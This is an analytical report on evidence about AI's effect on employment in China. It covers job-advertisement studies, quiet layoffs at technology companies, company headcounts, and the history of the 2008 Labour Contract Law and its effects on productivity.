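Suppose a customer-service agent spends 60% of the day answering routine questions, which scores 0.9, and 40% calming angry customers, which scores 0.3. The job's exposure is then:

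0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

The agent's employer could use AI to dismiss people, use it to answer more customers with the same staff, or not use it at all. The score would be 0.66 in every case, so exposure does not measure job losses. Many scores also don't distinguish tasks that AI can take over from tasks that it only speeds up.

Companies also take time to use what AI can already do. According to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026), the AI company Anthropic estimated in March that AI could in theory handle 94% of computing and mathematical tasks but that people used it for 33%. However, exposure scores reflect what models could do when they were assigned. Models have improved a great deal since the spring, so older scores probably understate what AI can do now.

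Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 people about their chatbot use and concludes that few of the 70 million jobs have been lost, because people mostly use AI privately and few employers have formally adopted it. Chatbot users are not an ideal group to ask, since graduates who weren't hired cannot know whether AI was the reason. The finding may also soon be out of date. The market research firm IDC, cited by Chan and Fu, found that the share of industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025.

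### How many new AI jobs are there?

Job advertisements are more useful than exposure scores because they record what employers do. But they show only that an employer intends to hire, not whether it did, and they don't cover dismissals.

The best-known figure, from the recruitment site Boss Zhipin, is a 74% rise in AI-related job postings in 2025. Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) also gives growth rates of 8.5% for 2023 and 36.5% for 2024. Together, the three rates imply that employers posted about 2.6 times as many AI jobs a month in 2025 as in 2022. The rates come without the number of postings, so they can't be compared with the number of jobs lost elsewhere.

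The base was probably small. Three of China's leading AI start-ups, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, together employ fewer than 2,000 people, according to rounded figures in Caixin's digest. Large internet companies also hire AI specialists, but most of the 12.7 million people graduating this year would need further training to do this work.

Xinhua, citing the networking and recruitment site Maimai, reports that new AI posts in the "new economy", roughly the technology-driven industries, rose 789% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

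Relabelling probably explains much of this rise. GMT8 Press' *From January to April 2026, the number of AI job positions increased* (2026) reports Maimai's figures for the first four months of the year, when AI posts grew 8.7-fold and all new-economy posts grew 22.6%. In Beijing, AI jobs made up 30% of new posts. If Beijing grew at the national rates, every 100 posts a year earlier would have become about 123, with AI posts rising from about 4 to 37 and all others falling from 96 to 86. Such a large shift to new kinds of work in one year is hard to believe, so many employers probably added AI to the descriptions of jobs they would have advertised anyway.

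Zhaopin counts jobs at companies in the AI industry, which avoids part of this problem, and finds much slower growth. According to a newsfeed item on the brokerage site Webull, such jobs rose 10.6% in the first half of 2026, while the number of companies recruiting rose 24.8%, so the average recruiting company advertised about 11% fewer jobs than a year before.

### Fewer advertisements for exposed office jobs

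Hiring has shrunk in several occupations where language models perform well. Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China* cites Zhaopin's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Demand for editors fell 29% from a year earlier, demand for customer-service staff fell 23% and demand for visual designers fell 21%, while demand for people with language-model skills rose 73%.

According to Li Shangyi (2025) in China Daily, a report by Peking University and Zhaopin found that the more exposed an occupation was to AI, the more its job postings fell between 2022 and 2024. Editing and translation had an exposure of 0.89.

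The largest study so far is *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), who collected 752.6 million job advertisements from five recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. Because the platforms were growing, the researchers measured each occupation's share of advertisements, not the number. They compared these shares between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026 for 962 occupations on the two largest platforms.

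More exposed occupations lost share, with a slope of −1.33. If two occupations' exposure differed by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the more exposed one lost, on average, about 23% of its share relative to the other. This is a large effect, but exposure accounts for only about 6% of the differences between occupations (the correlation is −0.25). Chen and colleagues also stress that a business cycle could produce the same pattern.

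A report published by ShanghaiTech University in July uses the same database, so it is not independent confirmation, but it gives figures for individual occupations. Some of these appear below, with changes in share calculated from the report's advertisement counts and percentage-point changes.

| Occupation | Exposure | Change in share of advertisements since late 2023 | Change in advertised pay |
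|---|---|---|---|
| Java programmer | 0.64 | −34% | +15% |
| Accountant | 0.56 | −42% | +6% |
| Customer-service agent | 0.50 | −49% | −2% |
| Meal courier | 0.39 | +73% | −8% |
| Factory operative | 0.36 | −25% | −9% |
| Ride-hailing driver | 0.35 | +90% | −27% |

The boom in courier advertisements explains little of the fall in office jobs' share. Delivery work gained about three percentage points of all advertisements, which would shrink every other occupation's share by a few percent, not by half. But factory operatives also lost a quarter of their share, even though a language model cannot do most of their work.

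Advertised pay rose for programmers and accountants but dropped sharply for drivers. If AI were simply making programmers and accountants less valuable, their pay should have fallen. Employers may have stopped advertising junior posts, which pay less, and that would push up the average even if nobody got a raise.

Other findings in the ShanghaiTech report fit that explanation. Job advertisements fell most for low-paid roles and those asking for one to three years' experience. The recruitment site Liepin also found that traditional entry-level office jobs were shrinking, according to Caixin's *AI Skills Are No Longer Optional as Salary Gap Widens in China* (2026).

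The Wire China reports two findings that suggest otherwise. Entry-level jobs have stayed at around 7% of all postings on Boss Zhipin. Graduates could still have fewer openings if total postings are falling, but the steady share gives no sign that employers are cutting junior jobs faster than others. The analytics firm Revelio Labs also found that Chinese postings were falling regardless of how exposed the jobs were to AI, whereas in the United States entry-level openings in highly exposed roles had dropped 40% since 2023.

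Revelio's finding is hard to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) supports Chen and colleagues. It found faster growth in less exposed occupations, although the most exposed quarter of occupations still had about 4.6 million postings in 2025. On balance, the evidence favours a real shift away from exposed occupations, because several datasets show it and the largest shows it under many different counting methods.

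ShanghaiTech also estimated that about 13.6 million job advertisements were missing over roughly three years, compared with how many there would have been if advertisements for AI-exposed occupations had kept pace with those for the least exposed ones. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison group. If advertisements for drivers and security guards rise sharply for reasons unrelated to AI, the calculation counts the difference as a shortfall in advertisements for office jobs.

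No one can convert the 13.6 million advertisements into a number of jobs, either. Li and Wang mention a dataset from another site in which 73 million advertisements covered about 300 million openings, or about four each. Employers also post the same opening repeatedly, so several advertisements can represent one job.

The two accounts of this database also differ on whether the tasks within jobs are changing. ShanghaiTech argues that employers are rearranging tasks and that occupations rarely vanish. Chen and colleagues found that the mix of tasks within surviving occupations did not shift away from work exposed to AI, but that employers advertised fewer jobs involving such work. Their measure uses broad task categories and could miss finer changes, but their findings give little support to the hope that AI will mostly change jobs without reducing their number.

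### Evidence from pay and from companies

Some recent Chinese studies try to isolate the effect of generative AI by comparing the job market before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It measures how exposed each Beijing neighbourhood's 2018 jobs were to generative AI, then compares how advertised pay changed in more and less exposed neighbourhoods after the release. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that pay in these neighbourhoods would otherwise have moved in parallel.

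An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall of about 13% in pay. The estimate rose slightly, to 14%, when He and colleagues allowed for the crackdown on technology firms, Covid and the property slump. They also shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, and only two shuffles produced a more extreme result.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI caused all of this. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimated effect was largest in 2023, at 17.5%, and by 2024 it had shrunk to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and few companies had adopted a Chinese equivalent by 2023. Any effect of AI should have grown as more companies adopted it. Some of the fall probably reflects a wider slump in Beijing's technology and finance districts that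 the controls did not fully capture.

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, report a more positive result. They combined 1.6 million AI job advertisements with a national household survey and found that each additional 1,000 AI postings in a city was associated with a 0.2% to 0.3% rise in local wages. The associated rise was 0.5% to 0.7% for women, with no measurable effect for men. But the wage data end in 2022, so the study covers an earlier kind of AI. It also measures wages, not employment.

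The most encouraging study of employment has the same problem of age. Peng Shuhong (2024), of Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics, measured listed companies' AI use by how they wrote about it in their annual reports. Companies that used more AI employed more people, because they became more productive and expanded. Cai Fang hopes AI will create jobs this way, but Peng found that it did so only when demand responded strongly to lower prices and the AI was capable and well suited to the company's work.

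Peng also found that competitors that had not adopted AI lost jobs. Part of the adopters' gain therefore came at their competitors' expense, and an industry could lose jobs overall even if every adopter in it grew.

Cheng (2025), in *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment*, found that as listed companies digitalised, they sought more managers, professionals and technicians, and fewer support staff and manual workers. Digitalisation covers far more than AI. Earlier technology helped people such as software developers and accountants, but their occupations are losing share in the newer job advertisements.

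None of the newer work measures total employment at Chinese companies before and after they adopted generative AI, so it does not directly contradict Peng. But it makes Peng's result a poor guide to the present. The technology Peng studied, which included voice and image recognition, could do much less office work than generative AI can, and weak consumer demand now makes it harder for companies to expand.

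### Other reasons for weak graduate hiring

Youth unemployment was already at a record high in mid-2023, when hardly any Chinese employer could have replaced a graduate with a chatbot, so most of it must have had other causes.

Slow demand is the most obvious possible cause of the weak job market. According to figures from the investment adviser Aletheia Capital in The Wire China, employment growth at listed companies fell from 6.4% in 2021 to 1% in 2024, then rose to 1.9% in 2025. Most of the slowdown came before AI spread widely through industry, and hiring improved a little in 2025, when IDC recorded the big jump in adoption. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics attributes the weak job market mainly to China's growing reliance on exports, because industry needs fewer workers than the rest of the economy. Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026) says that the AI boom has lifted production and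 exports but done little for household demand.

The property slump is a large part of that weakness. Citi estimates that property accounted directly and indirectly for almost 30% of China's economy at its peak. It is now down to around 13%. The slump destroyed millions of construction jobs, though few of those would have gone to graduates. It also made homeowners feel poorer and spend less, which hurts the shops, advertisers and service companies that hire graduates.

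Chen and colleagues tested whether the property and technology cycles could explain the decline in advertised jobs' exposure to AI. The decline remained when they excluded real estate, construction, and information and software, so a slump confined to those industries is an unlikely explanation. Weak spending across the whole economy could still be a cause, since sales jobs, which decline when customers buy less, were among those that shrank most.

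Government regulation hit graduates more directly, through crackdowns on private education, finance and online platforms, which had once offered them good careers. The campaign against technology companies began before generative AI arrived and could explain why pay in Beijing's most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021.

There are also more graduates, and many have qualifications that employers do not want. Zhang Dandan and colleagues (2025) studied 1.62 million matches between applicants and jobs on Zhaopin from January 2021 to July 2025. Nearly 60% of applications likely to lead to a hire were for jobs that required less education than the applicant had. Almost 45% of applicants with at least a junior-college degree matched with jobs outside their field. Both kinds of mismatch have been getting worse.

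A surplus of graduates should lower their pay and lengthen their job searches, but it does not obviously explain why employers advertise fewer office jobs. Chen and colleagues' data count against one possible explanation, that employers with plenty of applicants fill a post from a single advertisement while delivery companies must keep advertising because couriers leave so often. When the researchers counted each distinct job description only once, which removes repeat postings, the slope became steeper, at −1.76.

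Weak demand and the surplus of graduates therefore probably explain most of the difficulty young people have had finding work. AI better explains why editing, translation and customer service have done worse than other office jobs. The causes can also reinforce each other. Before AI, a publisher with falling revenue might have kept a junior editor because somebody had to do the editing. Now it can cut the job and use AI to maintain its output.

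Vincent Chan, a strategist at Aletheia, told The Wire China that the weak labour market of the past year or two "hasn't really included the impact of AI yet". That was a reasonable description of the national totals in June, but not of the occupations exposed to AI. If he is right about the totals, most of AI's effect is still to come, and the job market is already weak.

### Will an ageing China need the automation?

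Some experts think a drop in jobs will matter less because China will have fewer workers. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University, told Chan and Fu that by 2050 the country would have fewer than two working-age adults for each retiree. Automation could then partly make up for the shortage of workers.

This is a good argument about the 2040s, but it applies much less to people graduating now. If the workforce shrank by 5 million people a year, it would take 14 years to shrink by the 70 million whose jobs Citi considers at risk, and AI could displace them much faster.

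The retirements would also have to come in the right occupations, since a retiring bricklayer does not create an opening for a translator. AI now threatens mainly office work, and The Wire China cites estimates that less than a quarter of China's workers do it. An ageing country will also need more people to care for the old. Robots that can work in homes and factories would fit the demographic argument better than chatbots do. An ageing population helps young office workers only if they are willing and able to take the jobs that older people leave, or if employers pay enough to attract them.

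### What evidence would settle the question?

China lacks the kind of evidence provided by a recent American study. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) examined what happened when companies adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that together employ 38% of American programmers. Early adopters were larger and had already been hiring more, so a simple comparison with other companies would mislead. Raymond and Dillon instead used the fact that companies review their software purchases on schedules set in advance, so some adopted Copilot sooner only because their review came up sooner.

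After a year, those companies were hiring 29% fewer technical staff per quarter. They had not lost or dismissed more people, and their total technical workforce had not measurably changed. Most of the decline in hiring was in junior jobs that consist largely of coding.

These results fit the hiring freeze that Zhang Dandan described to Caixin in June. Zhang also said that many people who lost jobs in small layoffs quickly found new ones. If Zhang is right, layoff figures would miss most of AI's effect in China.

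The survey promised in the October guidelines could provide similar evidence if officials asked each company when it began using AI and for what, then linked the answers to social insurance records showing the ages of workers who joined and left. Officials would also need to add workers' occupations and include contractors and agency workers, whom companies can drop without dismissing an employee.

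Researchers could then compare companies that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their sales, as Raymond and Dillon did. If junior hiring fell at adopters soon after they began using AI, but not at similar companies that had not yet adopted it, AI would be the likely cause. If it fell equally at both, weak demand would be a better explanation. The survey would also need job totals for whole industries. Otherwise it could repeat the omission Peng identified, counting the jobs that adopters gain but not those their competitors lose.

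## Does pressure on employers keep people in work?

Chinese technology companies have kept cutting staff since the labour ministry's reported warning. Many cut in small steps and start with contractors, though some have made large cuts. The pressure has probably delayed some dismissals of regular employees, but there is no good evidence so far that it has raised the number of people in work.

### Quiet layoffs

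Reuters' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, from June 2026, draws on accounts from nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising. The "quiet" layoffs they describe are small, unannounced cuts in which a firm drops contractors, leaves vacancies unfilled or hires fewer graduates.

One of the nine, Liu, is a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou. The company told staff to use AI tools, including an agent called OpenClaw. It began dropping contractors in March and has also reduced graduate hiring. Liu doesn't know how many people have gone. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division said AI-driven cuts had begun in parts of the company and would probably continue through gradual reductions and by not replacing people who leave.

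The most direct evidence that government pressure affects staffing decisions comes from a senior manager at a big financial technology company, who said private firms would have to make room for "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs that could cause social instability. If so, firms will keep some people they would otherwise dismiss. But the manager also said that every big Chinese technology company was already restructuring, and that AI had largely replaced marketing and front-end jobs. The manager did not estimate how many surplus workers firms were keeping.

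Most of the other interviewees could describe the cuts better than the reasons for them. Liu can see contractors leaving, but she may not know why her employer chose them. Companies often drop contractors first when they want to save money, whether or not a ministry has warned them about job losses. He Shujing, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, expects big technology firms to hire less and be cautious about direct cuts. That would be a sensible response both to official pressure and to uncertainty about how much work AI can reliably do.

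Some employers are also measuring how much their staff use AI. A data engineer told Reuters that his manager had begun ranking employees by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and would link the ranking to performance reviews. This could give firms another way to remove people without saying that AI replaced them, since someone with a poor review may agree to leave. Token use is a bad measure of performance because an employee can use many tokens and achieve little. One department at Alibaba publicly praised an engineer for using 17 billion tokens in a month, but did not publish the next month's ranking.

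### Large layoffs did not stop

Around the time of the reported warning, Baidu began its largest layoffs in years. Employees cited in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025) said the cuts ranged from 10% to 25% across business lines and came close to 30% in some departments. Nobody outside the company and the ministry knows whether Baidu had received the warning by then. If it had, the warning did not prevent a large layoff, though it could have made the layoff smaller or its terms more generous.

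Baidu offered some people severance of up to "N+3.5", two and a half months' pay more than the usual N+1. An employee with two years' service would get five and a half months' pay under the best package, but only four months' pay for winning an unlawful dismissal lawsuit. The best package matches or exceeds the court award for up to three and a half years of service, so a young employee offered it has little reason to sue. A company with enough money can therefore avoid the dismissal rules by paying workers to leave, which is lawful if they agree.

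Chan and Fu describe another large layoff. The boss of Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. The mass-layoff rules apply to cuts of 20 or more people, although a company can avoid them if it persuades each person to leave by agreement. The timing suggests that the boss was thinking about AI, but it doesn't show that AI could do the work of everyone who was laid off.

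Meituan's cuts are harder to measure. According to screenshots on social media in late May, the company would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June. Chen (2026) reports in *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* that Meituan denied this. Chinese companies call layoffs "optimisation", or *youhua*. Internal sources and recruiters told Chen that technology companies including Baidu and Xiaomi had been trimming their teams.

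Meituan later said that fewer than 2,000 employees had left in two months. Time Weekly's *管理层也不好干了！* (2026) compares this figure with the 112,100 employees listed in the company's annual report for 2025. The departures were less than 1.8% of the workforce, or about 11% over a year at the same pace. Ordinary resignations could account for much of that.

But a small total can include deep cuts in particular teams. 36Kr's *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人* (2026) describes a Meituan team that still existed on paper after almost everyone in it had been told to leave. A count of employees who have left also omits contractors and people still working out their notice. Wang Jing, a Meituan employee, kept her job in the round of layoffs that ended on 30 June, then learned that her last day would be 20 July. Workers call this pattern "rolling" layoffs. A company trying to avoid attention would probably cut jobs this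 way, but a company unsure how many people it needs might do the same.

Young employees have also lost their jobs. 36Kr describes Lin Yue, an engineer who joined the travel company Ctrip straight from university and was dismissed after a year. He earned 25,000 yuan a month, or 300,000 a year, and dismissing him would normally cost two months' pay, or 50,000 yuan. Lin thought new staff were also less productive with AI than experienced colleagues, who knew the business and could judge what the AI produced. At another company, an employee told Time Weekly that the highest earners were most at risk, even those with top performance ratings. Both patterns make sense for firms that want to save money, and neither is evidence that the warning gave young employees much special protection.

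### What company headcounts show

Company filings give more reliable numbers than interviews, but they cover only employees and don't show why people left. The headcounts in the table come from press reports of these filings. The 2021 figure for Baidu and the end-2025 figures are rounded or calculated from reported percentages.

| Company | Earlier headcount | Later headcount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
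| Alibaba, 2022 to early 2025 | 254,941 (March 2022) | 124,320 (March 2025) | −51% |
| Alibaba, rest of 2025 | 124,320 (March 2025) | about 128,000 (end of year) | +3% |
| Baidu, 2021 to 2024 | about 45,500 (peak) | 35,900 (end of 2024) | −21% |
| Baidu, 2025 | 35,900 (end of 2024) | about 33,400 (end of year) | −7% |
| Tencent, 2022 to 2024 | 108,436 | 110,558 | +2% |

Alibaba's workforce halved, mostly because the company sold its hypermarket chain, Gaoxin Retail (also known as Sun Art), according to its annual report as cited in Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts*. The chain's workers dropped out of Alibaba's headcount without necessarily losing their jobs.

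Baidu's decline looks more like real job cuts, but most of it came before the end of 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now. Tencent's workforce shrank by about 3,000 in 2023 and grew by about 5,000 in 2024, according to Caixin. Headcounts at the three companies did not follow a common pattern that AI could easily explain.

None of these figures covers 2026, when most of the reported quiet layoffs took place. They can't yet show whether the warning changed anything.

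The companies had other reasons to cut jobs. PulseAugur's *China's tech giants quietly cut jobs amid AI pivot and economic pressures*, an AI-written summary of a news article, reports that experts mainly blame the slow economy and weak consumer demand. Alibaba (2026) reported in its June-quarter results that it was deliberately shrinking some direct sales and had combined its domestic and international e-commerce businesses. Such mergers often create duplicate jobs.

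AI can also lead to job losses by using up money that would otherwise pay wages. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% from a year earlier to 67.7 billion yuan, mostly because of AI infrastructure, and the company spent 44.7 billion yuan more cash than it brought in. If it dismissed a salesperson to help pay for chips, the investment in AI would be a cause of the dismissal even though no AI was doing that person's work. It is unclear whether the ministry's reported instruction covers such a case. A firm asked to prove that AI played no part in its job cuts would find it hard to answer honestly.

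### The claim of 130,000 lost jobs

A much larger figure has circulated since the summer. OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu cut about 130,000 jobs in 18 months, mainly because of AI. IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition*, an Indian news agency story of 9 July, gives the same total and credits the Daily Mirror, a Sri Lankan newspaper. (A lakh is 100,000.) The total cannot be traced beyond that newspaper to any company filing or survey.

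The parts that can be checked do not support it:

- **Alibaba** accounts for about half, with a fall from 194,000 employees to 128,000. That matches its decline over 2025. But Alibaba was already down to 124,320 by March 2025, after the hypermarket sale, and its headcount then *rose* by almost 4,000. Alibaba's results for the March 2026 quarter also list Sun Art among the businesses it had disposed of.
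- **Baidu** supposedly cut nearly 10,000 people. Its headcount fell by about 9,600 between 2021 and the end of 2024, so the story may have presented three years of cuts as recent. In 2025 the fall was about 2,500.
- **JD.com**, which is not one of the five companies, was supposedly planning 12,000 cuts. Fortune (2019) reported plans for up to 12,000 cuts at JD in April 2019. The new claim may simply be the old one.

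Without JD, Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan would have to have cut more than 50,000 jobs combined for the story to be correct, and it gives no numbers for any of them. It also says companies were cutting jobs while profits grew, but Alibaba made an operating loss in the March quarter.

The 130,000 figure is therefore useless as a count of AI layoffs, and probably of layoffs in general. Chan and Fu write more cautiously that China's technology giants have "cut or restructured" tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. That may well be right, but their description includes jobs that changed without disappearing.

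### JD.com's promise and the effect of attrition

JD.com has pledged to protect its 900,000 staff, which makes it the most prominent company to promise what the government wants. It is also automating, and in October 2025 its logistics arm announced plans to buy 3 million robots, 1 million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones over five years.

JD can keep its promise and still automate if it grows fast enough to need both people and machines. It has grown quickly before. Fortune's figures for 2019, in which 12,000 people were about 8% of the workforce, imply a total of around 150,000. JD could also keep its promise to every current employee and still shrink its workforce, because couriers and warehouse workers leave all the time and it doesn't have to replace them.

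A simple example shows who gains when a company shrinks this way. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, AI means it needs only 7,000, and 10% of staff leave each year. If it dismisses nobody and hires nobody, its workforce changes as follows:

| | Staff at year's end | Average staff above 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Year 2 | 8,100 | 1,550 |
| Year 3 | 7,290 | 695 |

Over three years, the firm provides about 4,700 more years of employment than if it had cut 3,000 people at once. This benefits employees, especially older ones. But a firm that had cut straight to 7,000 would then have hired about 700 people a year to replace leavers. Under attrition, those 2,100 openings over the three years disappear, and many would have gone to graduates. The workforce still falls to 7,000 during the fourth year.

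Such pressure can keep more people in work for a while. The gain is largest in the first year and goes to people who already have jobs, while youth unemployment could get worse. The example assumes that the firm would otherwise have dismissed all 3,000 workers immediately. If it would have cut jobs gradually anyway, as many firms do when they are unsure how well a new technology works, the pressure has less effect.

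### What happened after the 2008 labour law

China has tried before to make jobs more secure, and employers responded by changing who employed their workers. The Labour Contract Law of 2008 required employers to provide written contracts or pay double wages. It also entitled workers to an open-ended contract after ten years with the same employer, or generally after two fixed-term contracts.

Some companies acted before the Labour Contract Law took effect. In late 2007 the telecoms company Huawei asked about 7,000 long-serving employees to resign and reapply for their jobs, which would have reset their years of service. After public criticism and pressure from the official trade union federation, Huawei suspended the plan.

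Many other employers turned to labour dispatch, in which an agency is the worker's legal employer and sends the worker to a client company. The client directs the work but has no employment contract to end when it returns the worker to the agency. The agency must give the worker a contract of at least two years and pay at least the local minimum wage when there is no work, but that wage is little protection for someone used to a technology salary.

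By 2011 China had about 37 million dispatched workers, roughly 13% of all company employees, according to a survey by the trade union federation. Another figure circulating at the time was 60 million. The law very likely contributed to the total, because it made direct employment more expensive but still allowed dispatch. Neither figure shows how much it contributed, since dispatch was already common in state-owned companies before 2008.

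The weakness came partly from the wording of the 2008 law, which said that companies should "generally" use dispatch for temporary, auxiliary or substitute jobs. Many employers used it for permanent, central ones. An amendment in force from July 2013 replaced "generally" with "only" and required equal pay for equal work. Rules that took effect in March 2014 limited dispatched workers to 10% of a company's workforce and gave companies two years to comply. Closing the gap took eight years, from the original law to the end of the two-year transition.

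Employers could still move the same workers to outsourcing. Formally, an outsourcing company sells a service and manages its own staff, so the limit on dispatch does not apply. The 2014 rules treat outsourcing as dispatch if the client directs the workers, but someone has to check whether it does. Caixin's *Outsourced Staff at China's Tech Giants Face 'Soft Dismissal'* (2025) reports that technology companies have increasingly used outsourced workers as they cut costs, and that some of these workers are left neither properly employed nor formally dismissed. The article appeared in November 2025, so the practice predates the ministry's reported warning.

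Research on the 2008 law is more favourable than the history of dispatch alone would suggest. *How Does China's New Labour Contract Law Affect Floating Workers?* (Li and Freeman, 2015) compared surveys of migrant workers in the Pearl River Delta, a manufacturing region in southern China, from before and after the law. More workers had written contracts afterwards, and having a contract made them more likely to have social insurance and less likely to go unpaid.

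*China's 2008 Labor Contract Law* (Gallagher, Giles and colleagues, 2015) used surveys of households and firms from 2009 and 2010. It found that local governments had made substantial efforts to enforce the law, though enforcement varied a lot between cities. It also found that the law had probably helped reverse a long drift towards informal work. Higher labour costs may have slowed the growth of manufacturing employment, but overall unemployment did not rise.

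That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because it is very difficult to separate the law's effect on total employment from the effects of two shocks. The global financial crisis destroyed millions of export jobs in the law's first year, and the government's huge stimulus then created others. The findings on contracts are more convincing, since neither the crisis nor the stimulus gave employers an obvious reason to start putting contracts in writing.

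The reported warning is likely to be less effective than the law was, because migrant workers could use the law in court and nobody can sue under an unwritten instruction. Stephen G. lists attrition, short contracts and labour dispatch as common ways around the limits on layoffs, and notes that many workers avoid arbitration partly because they fear a record of it will put off future employers. Officials can object to a switch to agency workers without waiting years for the law to be amended, but they have to notice the switch first, and companies have an incentive to hide it.

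### How to find out whether the warning worked

Interviews can show how companies cut jobs, but not how many jobs they cut. Reporters also hear more from people who have lost work, or fear losing it, than from people who kept their jobs because a manager dropped a plan for layoffs. Nobody can directly observe the layoffs that were prevented, so press coverage may make the warning look less effective than it is.

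Researchers could estimate the number by comparing warned companies with similar ones that got no warning, before and after late 2025. The ministry presumably knows which companies it spoke to. It probably chose firms that it expected to cut jobs, so the comparison would be useful only if the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The data would need to record hires and exits every month by age and type of contract. Different effects of the warning would leave different patterns at the companies that received it:

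| Effect of the warning | Regular staff leaving | Young people hired | Contractors leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps more people in work | Fewer | No change | No change |
| It protects staff at graduates' expense | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| It protects staff at contractors' expense | Fewer | No change | More |
| It has no effect | No change | No change | No change |

The 2026 reports suggest a mix of the effects in the two middle rows, but they come from too few companies to show how large either one is.

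The social insurance records that could reveal AI's effect on hiring would also help show whether pressure on employers keeps people in work. Officials would need to add the client company of each agency or outsourced worker. They would also need to record whether people resigned, accepted a pay-off, reached the end of a contract or were dismissed, because a company under pressure can replace one kind of exit with another. The records should follow each worker from job to job, so that a hypermarket cashier is not counted as laid off when the employer changes hands.

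## Does protecting jobs slow productivity and AI adoption?

If official pressure makes firms keep surplus staff, they should produce less per worker than they could. Chan predicts this for Chinese technology companies, while Scanlon predicts that fear of unrest may slow the spread of AI. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for the reported warning, so the best available evidence comes from earlier changes in dismissal law.

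The evidence is mixed. After US courts made dismissal riskier, American plants became less efficient, but companies also seem to have innovated more. In China, stricter labour law has been associated with higher productivity across the economy, and labour-intensive industries bought more robots after the Labour Contract Law of 2008. Chinese industry also adopted AI quickly in 2025, but most of that year came before the warning.

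### Comparing firms before and after a change in the law

Countries with strict dismissal laws differ from countries with weak ones in so many ways that a simple comparison says little. Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences, the method behind the Beijing pay study. Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 108 in a state that makes dismissal harder, and from 100 to 112 over the same years in a similar state that leaves its law alone. The estimated effect of the law is:

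(108 − 100) − (112 − 100) = −4

Productivity rose in both states, but by four points less where the law changed.

It also matters which kind of productivity a study measures. Output per worker rises whenever a firm gives its workers more machines. Economists use total factor productivity for the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour *and* capital. In a standard textbook formula, where *A* is total factor productivity:

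output per worker = *A* × (capital per worker)^(1/3)

If a law makes firms 2% less efficient but leads them to use 10% more capital per worker, output per worker still rises by about 1%. The law would then appear to raise productivity in a study of output per worker but lower it in a study of total factor productivity.

### American courts and the cost of dismissal

Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. From the 1970s, many state courts created exceptions. Some let workers sue if the employer had acted in bad faith, for example by firing a salesperson to avoid paying a commission. The rulings came in different years in different states, so researchers are unlikely to mistake a national recession for their effect.

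In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the rulings of 1970 to 1999 using Census Bureau data on individual workplaces. After a state adopted the protections, fewer people moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms started. Plants used more capital per worker, and their total factor productivity fell. This is the best support for the critics' view, because it suggests that firms facing dismissal costs chose a less efficient mix of workers and machines.

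*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) uses the same wave of rulings and finds more innovation and *more* new firms. Its explanation is based on what economists call hold-up. Suppose an engineer can spend two years on a risky design. If she expects her employer to dismiss her once it works and keep the whole gain, she will put in less effort. A rule against bad-faith dismissal makes this less likely, so she works harder and the firm has more reason to fund the design.

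The same economists found a similar pattern across countries in *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2013). According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, strict dismissal laws were associated with more innovation and growth in five countries between 1970 and 2002, especially in industries that depend on innovation. Other kinds of labour law showed no such link, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because innovative countries pass more worker-friendly laws of every kind.

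The findings on efficiency and innovation are compatible, because a factory can run less efficiently while the company's engineers invent more, and inventions may take years to raise output. But the findings on new firms contradict each other. Acharya and colleagues put most weight on rules against bad-faith dismissal, which protect inventors more directly than other exceptions do, and this may explain part of the difference. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is a reliable guide to how dismissal rules affect Chinese start-ups.

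Hold-up could matter a great deal for AI. An employee who works out how AI can do half of her job gives her employer a reason to dismiss her, so she may keep the method to herself. The "digital avatars" that Workers' Daily complained about give staff the same reason to be careful. Secure employees should be more willing to help their firms adopt AI. But the reported warning offers employees little security, because they cannot enforce it and may never have heard of it.

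### Productivity and investment after China's 2008 law

The Labour Contract Law took effect across China on a single date, so researchers cannot compare provinces with and without it. They usually compare firms the law affected more, such as those with many workers relative to their assets, with firms it affected less.

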